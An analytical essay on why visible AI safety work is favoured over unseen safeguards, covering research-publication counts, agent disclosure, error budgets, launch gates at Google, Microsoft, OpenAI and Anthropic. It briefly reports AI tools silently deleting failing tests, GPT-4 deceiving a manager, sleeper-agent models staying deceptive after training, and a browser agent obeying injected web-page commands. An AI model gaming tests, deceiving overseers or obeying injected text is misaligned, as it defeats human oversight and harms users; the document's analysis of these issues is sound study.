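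If visible work earns more credit, as in the multitask model, we would expect people to do more safety work that can be demonstrated. Some of this work is very informative. For example, the insider trading demonstration shows that GPT-4 can deceive a manager, though not how often it would.

A high refusal rate looks good on a slide but is less informative than it seems. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the safeguard gets in the way of harmless users. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites papers which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English.

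### What researchers publish

Silva mainly asked whether AI safety research deals with racism, and found that none of the safety papers in the study named Black communities. The study also counted the subjects safety researchers choose. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 in which safety was a main goal. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

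Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 761 papers, compared with 422 for red-teaming, 398 for alignment training, and 18 for monitoring. About 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems.

The gap between red-teaming and monitoring is what we would expect if researchers preferred work they could demonstrate. But only 14 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, and only 3 about model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave), though these subjects produce some of the most vivid demonstrations in the field. Interpretability may have come first because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, academics can study it without the largest models and publish the results easily.

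The monitoring count is also low partly because Silva assigned each paper one main subject and put work on the reliability of deployed models in a separate class from safety. Definitions can change such counts a lot. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted a different collection by keywords and found almost as many pure safety papers (2,874) as pure ethics papers (2,959), while Silva found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers.

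Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about training models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a model more helpful, which customers notice.

Only one of the 80 papers was about model organisms. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid this work because alarming examples could hurt their reputation or lead to regulation. If so, companies prefer safety work that makes their products look good over work that produces vivid examples of their own models lying.

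Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that safety research at five AI companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. They compared the companies with six American universities, using a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

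Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risks in real use, such as "hospital" and "misinformation", and found them in about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The percentages in the table are calculated from Strauss and colleagues' counts.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
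| Medical use | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

The companies devoted twice as large a share of their research as the universities did to made-up answers and coding errors, which can embarrass a presenter. Their share for misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't watching the demo, was about a third of the universities' share. This fits the argument about visibility, but the numbers are small and keywords are a rough guide; only 26% of the medical papers were about safety.

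Universities have no product to launch, yet they also published little about deployed systems, which suggests another explanation. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a lack of access, because companies keep to themselves the logs that would show how people use their models.

Paper counts are a poor measure of how engineers spend their time, so they can't show that companies spend more hours on red-teaming than on monitoring. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies widely use both. An engineer can spend a year routing alerts to the right people and have nothing to publish, while a red team can turn a month's work into a paper. Companies may also keep useful work secret from competitors. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly for this reason.

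### What developers disclose about their agents

Product documents are closer to what a company wants its customers to see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent AI agents, as of 31 December 2025. Seven researchers searched public documents, websites and demos, but didn't test how the agents behaved. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents.

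The researchers found no public information for 17% of all entries and 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240). Developers published capability benchmark results for nine agents and internal safety results for five. Only four agents had their own system cards. Many developers build on another company's model, and a system card for the model alone doesn't cover what an agent might do with a customer's email and payment details.

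The difference between nine and five is small, and most developers published neither kind of result. For example, Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that can carry out tasks without waiting for approval, had no published benchmark scores, safety evaluations or outside tests. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could be made to follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but no safety results for Comet.

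Developers disclosed more when their customers had a reason to ask. All but five agents had documents, such as security certifications, showing compliance with business standards. Yet agents built for businesses lacked public information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Developers of the business agents mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. Corporate buyers may ask for a certificate without asking how the agent handles web pages designed to trick it.

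A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public information. A company that monitors its agent carefully but doesn't disclose it looks the same in the index as one that doesn't monitor at all. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), also contained plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for including agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

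### Problems that leaders can understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that solving the safety problems that company leaders and policymakers easily understand can make things worse. Dai calls these problems legible. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they know that a legible problem remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without solving them.

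Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of human extinction, or even increases it. The most valuable work, in Dai's view, is making illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them.

For example, suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of solving an illegible problem, and the company will release its system as soon as it solves a legible one. If that takes three years, the researchers have a 49% chance of solving the illegible problem before the release. If extra staff solve the legible problem in two years, the chance falls to 36%. But if the company will release the system in two years regardless, the extra staff only make it safer.

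Several replies to Dai's post therefore question whether leaders really wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument could be limited to problems that would stop a release, which makes it easier to defend but means it applies to far fewer problems.

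OpenAI's launches support only part of the argument. Dai's claim that leaders act on what they understand fits the company's release of a flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' vague unease. But testers of the original GPT-4o reportedly had to meet a launch date, so solving a legible problem faster would probably not have led to an earlier launch.

Dai's post began with unease about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that a poor specification of how its model should behave was very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. Without Carlsmith, the commenter thought, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also argued that researchers make the most progress once they can demonstrate a problem, because they can then run experiments on it.

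Working on legible problems may also help researchers solve less legible ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. On this view, work on today's models might teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai accepts this is possible but asks whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

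Another researcher, John Wentworth, worried that solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as his main example. The flattering version of GPT-4o may be a mild case, since OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval.

Other commenters asked how anyone could tell important illegible problems from unimportant ones. If a problem is obscure because it doesn't matter, Dai's advice would take scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, expecting most readers to dismiss them, but later published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One problem on it is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. It is hard to imagine a test that would settle this.

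A problem can be legible and still get little attention. Any executive can understand why a system needs monitoring, but monitoring adds nothing to a demo. Dai's argument is about dangers that leaders fail to recognise, and a good demonstration can make them recognise such a danger. The argument therefore supports demonstrating a neglected problem, but not assigning more people to one that leaders already take seriously.

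### What demonstrations can achieve

Demonstrations have often led to safety work that an audience wouldn't see. GPT-4's red team and Du Pont's maintenance game both prompted such work by showing people a harm before it happened.

Without a demonstration, a company may act only after an accident, as Uber did after Elaine Herzberg's death. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. A convincing demonstration in June might have persuaded OpenAI to do so before Hugging Face was harmed.

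Demonstrations can also create a field of research. According to Silva, AI ethics grew out of studies that documented discrimination by systems already in use, including ones for face analysis, health care and search. One of these studies found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The field later got its own conferences. These studies took much more work than a staged example, but each showed people outside the field a specific harm.

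Legislators may respond to demonstrations too. Delaney and colleagues expected clear evidence of deception by AI models to make new regulation more likely, though they don't give an example of a law that resulted from such a demonstration. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that if security research keeps showing that attacks succeed and defences fail, the results could support more cautious policies.

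A demonstration also gives other people something to check. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Another team can repeat the experiment or try a better safeguard on the same kind of model. A funder with nothing to test has to rely on the researcher's reputation and arguments.

Funders sometimes support work that offers little to demonstrate. The British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to a program that aims to produce mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to fund such research, because it is unlikely to improve their current products.

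### Which safety work to expect more and less of

If demonstrations strongly influence which safety work gets done, companies will probably do most of the work that makes a product look better. Outsiders such as security researchers and government institutes gain more from showing that a company's product is unsafe.

| Kind of work | What an audience can see | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters for well-known dangers | A refusal, or a better score | High |
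| Reducing made-up answers | Better answers | High |
| Red-teaming | A striking failure, ideally one the company has fixed | High |
| Showing that a released product misbehaves | A striking failure that embarrasses the company | Low in companies, higher outside |
| Data validation, logs, monitoring and rollback | Nothing when all goes well | Low |
| Studying harms that build up slowly or affect few people | Little until someone follows users for months | Low |
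| Problems that leaders don't yet recognise | Nothing until someone finds a clear example | Low |

Red-teaming could produce hundreds of papers a year and still leave serious dangers undiscovered. Calling it over-supplied would require evidence that the same hours would prevent more harm elsewhere, and none of the counts provides that evidence.

The same kind of work can also have both visible and unseen parts. A red team gets attention for finding a flaw, and the engineers get some for fixing it before launch. Someone then has to repeat the test on every later version, usually with nothing new to report. We should expect companies to neglect these repeat tests more than the original search, unless they are automated.

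## Engineering rules that give unseen work a fixed place

A team is more likely to repeat a dull test if it must pass the test before releasing the next version. Google and other software companies have written rules like this for several kinds of unseen work, so engineers don't have to argue for that work before every launch. The rules change what people gain or lose by skipping a safeguard, but people can often get around them.

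### Error budgets

At Google, developers build new features and site reliability engineers keep the services running. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's site reliability handbook, the company judges developers largely on how fast they ship and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. Developers therefore want more releases than reliability engineers do. If the two groups bargain over how much to test, the result may depend on who negotiates better.

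An error budget replaces the bargaining with a number that both groups accept in advance. Product managers set a target for the share of time the service should work, and the monitoring system measures the actual share. A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Developers can release new versions only until this budget runs out. The rule also gives a company a reason to pay for monitoring, because without monitoring nobody knows how much of the budget is left.

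Suppose a service has two outages in a 30-day month.

| Day | Cause of the outage | Length | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A faulty release | 18 minutes | 25.2 minutes |
| 19 | A database failure | 30 minutes | −4.8 minutes |

After the first outage, the developers know that another 26 minutes of failure would stop their next launch, so they have their own reason to test carefully. After the second outage, releases stop. If the company starts a new budget every calendar month, the developers can release again after 12 days. If it counts the previous 30 days, they have to wait 17 days for the first outage to drop out of the count.

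Under *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google template, a team that has overspent its error budget over the previous four weeks may release only security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults. If the team's own code or procedures caused the overspend, it must also work on reliability. If a company-wide network failure caused it, the team can keep building features but can't release them until the freeze ends. The template describes the freeze as "permission to focus exclusively on reliability", not a punishment. In the multitask model, a freeze temporarily removes the credit for shipping features, so engineers have less reason to neglect safeguards.

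The reliability target is below 100% because further improvements get expensive. Google estimates that each one may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and someone using an unreliable phone may not notice the difference. If a service earns $1 million, raising its target from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900 in extra revenue. That calculation suits an advertising system better than a medical one because it leaves out losses to anyone but the company.

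The rule works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A team that keeps running out of budget can also ask for a looser target. At 99.8%, the budget would be 86.4 minutes, enough to cover both outages. A looser target can be reasonable. In 2006, Google gave YouTube a lower target than its business products because YouTube was changing quickly and new features mattered more. But if a company loosens the target whenever the budget would stop a launch, the budget no longer limits launches.

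Small, constant failures can make the rule hard to live with. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) tests a Google policy on hypothetical cases involving a 99.9% service that uses half its error budget on background errors. That leaves only 21.6 minutes for everything else, and the first outage in the example would reduce this to 3.6. Features also pile up during a freeze, and if the team then releases them all at once, it will be harder to tell which one caused the next failure.

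### Harm that never registers as downtime

A service can harm people without using any of its error budget. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google considers the second fault serious enough to justify taking the whole service down while engineers fix it.

Suppose 400 people open the app and see a stranger's contacts. The server answered all 400 requests, so the leak uses none of the budget. The engineers then rightly shut the service down for two hours, which uses almost three months' worth of the budget and stops the team's releases.

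Thurgood's partial remedy requires a team to work on reliability even if its monitoring system failed to count the errors that would have broken the target. It is partial because someone must still discover those errors first.

A company could also count wrong results as failures, but this can take a lot of checking. If an AI agent issues 10,000 refunds a day with a target of 99.9% correct, staff would need to check about 3,000 refunds without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that it meets the target. At 100 checks a day, that would take a month. During that month, an agent that only just met the target would make about 300 mistakes. For leaks of private data, a company might do better to set the error budget to zero and stop the service at the first confirmed case.

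### Readiness reviews

An error budget can't protect the first users, because a new service has no record of failures to count. Some companies therefore hold a production-readiness review, in which engineers from outside the team check that a service has monitoring, a way to roll back and someone to answer the alerts. A launch checklist includes similar checks that the team can complete itself.

Reviewers will probably be stricter if a bad decision means they get woken at night. Google's reliability engineers have traditionally reviewed a service before agreeing to run it. If it isn't ready, they can decline, and the developers have to keep answering its alerts. The Chief I/O's *Determining Error Budgets and Policies that Work for Your Team* describes a similar threat that applies after operations staff have taken over a service. If the service stays outside its error budget for too long,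 they can hand the pager back to the developers.

Under this arrangement, developers who care mostly about a launch date may accept the pager and give users a service that failed its review. A stricter company blocks the launch until the team fixes the problem or gets an exemption. Exemptions are easy to grant and forget. Thurgood's template lists its author, reviewer and approver, and sets a date about a year later to revisit the policy. If an exemption had a named approver and an expiry date, people would at least know whom to ask when the promised monitoring hasn't appeared.

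### The ML Test Score

A general checklist can miss faults specific to machine learning. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out 28 tests drawn from Google's experience running machine learning systems, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and sharing the results, and a full point if a program runs it repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals, so it can't exceed seven.

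The parcel company from the earlier examples might score as follows.

| Area | Example of a test | Done by hand | Automated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A schema describes the expected data | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Model | Quality is good enough for every important group | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | The team can restore an earlier model quickly | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | Live data matches training data | 2 | 0 | 1 |

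The company has earned 13 of the 28 points, but its score is 1. Breck and colleagues say a system with this score may have serious holes in its reliability. Adding the two missing data tests wouldn't change the score. Automating the two monitoring tests would double it, and automating three more would raise it to 3.5, which counts as strong enough for a system a business depends on. A team that wants a better score therefore has to work on its weakest area, even if nobody outside the team can see the improvement.

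The drawback is that an engineer can finish useful work and see no change in the score. Breck and colleagues recognised this but didn't know how it would affect adoption of their system. Every test is also worth the same number of points, so a team can start with the easy ones.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google about the tests. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test, although at least half the teams had done some work on most of the tests. Breck and colleagues thought that perhaps the most important test was the one that compares the data a model receives in use with the data it learned from. Mismatches had caused failures at many teams, yet this test was one of the least common, partly because it is difficult to build.

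Some teams had left monitoring to the engineers of a larger system that supplied their data or delivered their predictions. They said those engineers would notice any problem. That might be true of big failures, but a small system's mistakes can go unnoticed among a large system's ordinary variation. The larger system may also tolerate data that the smaller one can't use.

### Whether checklists become box-ticking

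People can complete a checklist without doing the work it is meant to check. In one interview, a team that worked with speech was asked whether its system treated different groups fairly. The team answered confidently that the system couldn't be biased, because "we just get vectors of numbers". The interviewers then asked whether the team had tested the system on African American Vernacular English or hired a varied group of people to rate its output. After a long pause, the team agreed that it hadn't considered this and would look into it.

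That team would have ticked the box on a form. A follow-up question about what it had actually done exposed the gap. Through other interviews, one team found a thousand-line file of completely untested code that prepared its model's inputs, and another realised it had no way of noticing if its worldwide service gave bad predictions in a single country. That second team had relied heavily on its own staff's experience of the product, as a team does when it judges a system by rehearsing a demo.

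Automated tests are harder to falsely mark as done, because a program has to run and produce a result. For example, Breck and colleagues recommend that a program check every new model before it reaches users and block it if its quality is too low. The program should compare the model with both the previous version and a fixed standard. If it compared the model only with the previous version and allowed a 1% drop each time, ten releases could reduce quality by almost 10% without any of them failing the check.

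Whether teams run a test also depends on how easy it is. Many of the 36 teams tried out new models on a small share of users first, usually because their release software made this simple. One team without such software tried this once and found it so painful that they would never do it again. A hypothetical system built with TFX, Google's standard machine-learning software, would have scored as "reasonably tested" before its engineers added anything of their own. A company may therefore get more safeguards by building a test into the tools everyone uses than by adding a question to a form.

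None of this establishes that higher scores prevent failures. Breck and colleagues checked that the scores matched people's general impressions of some Google systems, but didn't compare the scores with later incidents. Their interviews show that good questions help teams find missing work, and that some teams then decided to do it.

### Gradual releases and rollback

Tests before a release can't reproduce everything that happens in real use, so a company can first give a new version to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release. Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions a day, and a new version spoils 2% of them. If the company takes a day to notice, 20,000 sessions go wrong if everyone has the new version, compared with 200 if only 1% of users do. A program can compare failure rates in the two versions and automatically restore the old one when the difference passes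 a threshold.

A canary release, which goes to a small share of users first, gives developers less reason to resist caution. They can still launch on the planned date, and nobody has to persuade a manager to withdraw a version that most users have never seen. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first day's 10,000 sessions. A longer first stage would help, which is why Google lists the size and duration of canary releases among the things its developers and reliability engineers argue about. The method also misses harms that nobody is measuring, as happened in OpenAI's small-scale test of its flattering update.

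Breck and colleagues found canary releases good at catching models that won't load or that produce impossible numbers. For example, a new model may need code that the older servers running it don't have. They still prefer to catch these faults in earlier tests, because a canary release comes long after the decision that caused the fault. They also advise teams to practise rolling back when nothing is wrong, so that an engineer doesn't discover during an emergency that the old version no longer works.

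### Post-mortems and on-call duty

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the repairs that should prevent another. Thurgood requires one whenever one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. For a 99.9% target that is about eight minutes, so both outages in the example would require a post-mortem. It must include at least one top-priority repair. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a top-priority item on its plan for the next quarter. Google's teams can read one another's quarterly plans, so a repair that would normally be invisible becomes a commitment that colleagues can check.

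Many companies hold blameless post-mortems, in which people can describe their mistakes without being punished. Austin's model of hidden shortcuts helps to explain why. If managers in the earlier example cut the reputation lost by reporting a delay from 4 units to 2, honesty is the better choice even when impossible deadlines are rare, as long as the colleague is honest too. The model is about missed deadlines, but an engineer who expects blame for an outage has a similar reason to keep quiet.

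A blameless post-mortem can also leave no one accountable. The repair is itself unseen work, so unless someone is responsible for it, the team may postpone it for the next demo, just as it postponed the original safeguard. And a post-mortem comes too late for the people harmed by the first failure.

Putting developers on call for their own systems addresses the same problem earlier. Engineers who skip a check may have to get up at two in the morning to deal with the consequences, and because they know the code, they can often fix the cause. But being on call encourages them to prevent alerts, which isn't quite the same as preventing harm, since a leak may not trigger an alert. They may also raise a threshold to get some sleep, or ignore alerts, as one engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues mostly did.

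The separate effects of post-mortems and on-call duty are difficult to measure because companies usually adopt them along with new tools and release procedures. The companies that write the best post-mortems might also have fixed their systems without them.

### Time reserved for upkeep

A team can also set aside part of every week or quarter for reducing technical debt, so that engineers don't have to show that each repair is worth more than a feature. To choose between repairs, Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends estimating how much of the error budget each would save. Suppose a service has six faulty releases a year, each causing 20 minutes of failure. Automatic rollback would cut this to five minutes each, saving 90 minutes a year, while a second copy of the database would prevent one 60-minute outage. If the two projects take the same effort, the team should build the rollback first.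 Engineers can also present the estimate alongside a feature's expected number of users, but like the error budget, it doesn't count leaks or wrong answers.

Reserving time for unseen work fails when managers treat that time as spare, as they tend to in the capability trap. Du Pont's maintenance program is some of the better evidence that protecting the time is worthwhile, although it ran in chemical plants, not software teams.

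AI coding tools could free hours for upkeep, but in some organisations managers have responded by expecting more. A developer interviewed for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google Cloud's software research group DORA, said that "deadlines and projects are on a shorter time crunch". Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, add that developers often use the time they save to check what the AI wrote.

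DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to calculating the returns on AI tools, calls this checking a "verification tax". DORA expects most organisations to become less productive for a while after adopting the tools, and warns that leaders may mistake the dip for failure and withdraw funding. It therefore advises them to budget for the dip. A team that restarts neglected maintenance could likewise ask its managers to plan for a temporary drop in productivity.

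### What surveys of software delivery show

In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 38% said that more than 16% of their releases caused a problem that needed repair. About 43% said they usually took more than a day to restore normal service after a faulty release. Although these figures are respondents' own estimates, faulty releases are common enough for rollback to matter at many companies.

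The survey also gives some evidence on whether safeguards slow a team down. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups by factors such as speed, stability and burnout. Two groups, with 40% of respondents between them, released quickly and had few failures, while another, with 15%, was stable but slower than average. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. The results do show that a team can have both, but the fast and stable teams may have simpler software or more experienced engineers, so the survey can't show that adding safeguards would make a particular team faster.

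DORA oddly cites another group of teams as proof that speed without stability is dangerous, even though it describes them as releasing slowly and having many failures.

People who used AI more reported faster delivery, better code and more unstable releases. DORA tested whether the instability did less damage among heavier users of AI, who might repair failures more quickly, and found no sign that it did. Instability still went along with burnout and worse products.

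Two of the practices that DORA examined are close to the rules above:

| Practice | Where teams did more of it, AI use went with | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing changes with version control, which stores earlier copies of the code | Larger gains in team performance | No direct reduction in instability |
| Making small changes | Larger gains in product performance, and less friction at work | Slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness |

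AI may make people feel effective by producing a lot of code at once, which would explain the second complication. A rule that limits the size of each change makes code easier to review but takes away some of that feeling, so an engineer judged on personal output might resist the rule even though it improves the product.

These are correlations. DORA called its findings "effects" in 2024 but comparisons in 2025, to avoid implying that it understood the causes. Its results also reversed, which is another reason for caution. Teams using more AI delivered software more slowly in 2024 and faster in 2025. DORA thinks that people and tools had adapted, which is plausible, but TechTarget reports that DORA had also changed how it measured the outcomes. A company could learn more by introducing a rule in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing their failures with those of the other half.

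Records of what teams did don't depend on the teams' opinions. CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, analysed more than 28 million automated runs of such tools. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports that average throughput rose by 59%, with almost all of the increase among the top teams. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that by August 2026 CircleCI's customers were running more checks in each run, and their success rate on the main copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low. The extra checks may have helped, but so may better AI models, and CircleCI profits when customers run more checks.

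### Rules for AI-written code and AI agents

AI coding tools put pressure on these rules by increasing the number of changes. Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring, rollback capacity and automated maintenance.

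A company that writes code faster without testing it better can lose part of the gain when it exceeds its error budget and has to freeze releases. Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Suppose a service has a 99.9% target, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and it fails for 30 minutes a month, 21 of them because of changes. If developers make twice as many changes and each is as risky as before, the service will fail for 51 minutes (2 × 21 + 9), and releases will stop. To stay within the budget, the average change has to cause about a fifth less failure than it used to.

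Developers of large models have adopted versions of several of these practices. Anthropic published what was in effect a post-mortem on Claude Code's decline and promised more gradual releases. OpenAI promised new launch gates after an update made its model flatter users, and put staff on call for its evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in. In each case, the company tightened the practice after outsiders had noticed a failure.

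The ML Test Score needs more adjustment because Breck and colleagues wrote mainly for teams that train their own models on a steady flow of new data. A team that rents a language model can't inspect the training data, but it can still check what its customers send. It can also ask the supplier to announce changes to the model, much as the first monitoring test requires for outside data sources. Rollback is less dependable, because the team can return to an earlier model only while the supplier still offers it.

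Rules that depend on automated tests also need protection from the agents that have to pass them. Gene Kim, a software researcher who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, has seen AI tools silently delete tests. If a release needs every test to pass, an agent can meet that condition by deleting the one that fails. A team can prevent this by letting an agent change the product's code but requiring a person to approve any change to the tests.

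## Who can delay a launch

A rule that requires someone's approval works only if that person is willing to refuse. In many companies, the manager who can waive a launch gate is also the one who promised the launch.

Suppose delaying a product would cost a company $10 million, and testers have found a fault that might cost it $100 million. The company should delay if the chance of that loss is above 10%. But the product's manager gets full credit for saving the $10 million and expects only a fifth of the blame for a failure, since it might come after the manager is promoted. The manager therefore does better by waiving the rule and launching on time unless the chance is above 50%.

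An independent reviewer, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, has no such reason to waive the rule. But a reviewer who gets blamed for failures and gets no credit for launches may want a delay even when the chance of a loss is 1%, and waiting then costs the company ten times what it saves on average. Companies therefore usually let the manager appeal to someone who answers for both costs, such as the chief executive. If the chief executive also badly wants the launch, every appeal may succeed. Even then, having a reviewer means the manager has to ask for the exemption openly and give a reason.

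### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's long use of outside reviewers shows what they can and can't do. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, told all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The next month Microsoft halted new work on Windows so that about 8,500 people could take security training and then search their own code for flaws. It had planned to stop for one month, but the work took about two and cost around $100 million.

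Because the halt covered the whole Windows division, an engineer who stopped to look for flaws didn't fall behind colleagues who kept building features.

In 2004 Microsoft made a permanent version of this work, the Security Development Lifecycle, mandatory for most of its products. Product teams have to check designs for ways an attacker might misuse them, scan code with automatic tools, and pass a final review by security specialists from outside the team. Under Microsoft's *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (2010), if the team and the specialists can't agree, the specialists can't approve the release, and the team must either meet the requirements or ask senior executives to decide.

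Security improved, at least in the products Microsoft measured. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), by Microsoft security specialists Lipner and Howard, compared server versions of Windows and reported 62 serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows 2000 and 24 in the first year of Windows Server 2003. Jeff Jones, another Microsoft employee, counted 119 known flaws in the first year of Windows XP and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista. Vista, released in 2007, was the first desktop version to go through the whole process.

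Microsoft's own staff produced both comparisons, and neither includes a similar company that changed nothing. Better programming tools could explain part of the fall. But more people were looking for flaws in Windows by 2007 than in 2001, so the counts may understate the improvement.

### A key that nobody replaced

In 2014 Microsoft broke up its central Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff into other divisions, but it kept the Security Development Lifecycle. There is no direct evidence that the reorganisation caused what followed.

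In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that open customers' accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft should have retired it long before. The company used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alert for keys that were too old.

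Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key doesn't affect them until someone steals it. Microsoft also failed to detect the intrusion. State Department staff detected it, using an alert they had written themselves and detailed logs that the department paid extra for.

Counts of software flaws would not have revealed this, because failing to replace a key isn't a flaw in a product's code. The security company BeyondTrust counted a record 1,360 flaws in Microsoft products in 2024, but the number of critical ones had fallen from 196 in 2020 to 78. So Microsoft could have been improving at the kind of work its reviewers checked while neglecting keys, alerts and logs.

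The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and suggested that its leaders consider delaying new features, much as Gates had in 2002. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft then tied a third of the individual performance part of top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. At Nadella's request, his cash bonus for the year was about half what it would otherwise have been, though rising share awards took his total pay to $79 million.

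In the multitask model, this gives the people who hear a product team's appeal a greater reward for unseen work. But the company still has to measure that work, and if a security plan leaves out the old keys, an executive can complete every item on it without addressing them.

Less than three weeks after Nadella's message, Microsoft presented Recall, a feature that saves frequent screenshots so that users can search them later. Outside researchers found that an early version stored text from the screenshots without adequate encryption, a problem that Microsoft's own reviews should have caught. Microsoft postponed the release only after that finding, days before it was due, and redesigned the feature. Nobody has yet shown that the change in bonuses reduced the number of breaches. In July 2025 attackers got around an incomplete fix to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke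 into hundreds of systems.

### The launch gates at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have written similar gates. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so executives have the final say, as they do at Microsoft. A board committee oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so executives can't easily hide from staff that they overruled the group. The gate also depends on partners respecting it, and Microsoft reportedly didn't when it released GPT-4 to Bing users in India.

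The Preparedness Framework, which sets these rules, requires safeguards only against harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

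Both companies have also reserved the right to lower their safeguard requirements if a competitor moves first. OpenAI writes that if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic wrote in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that in a similar situation "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

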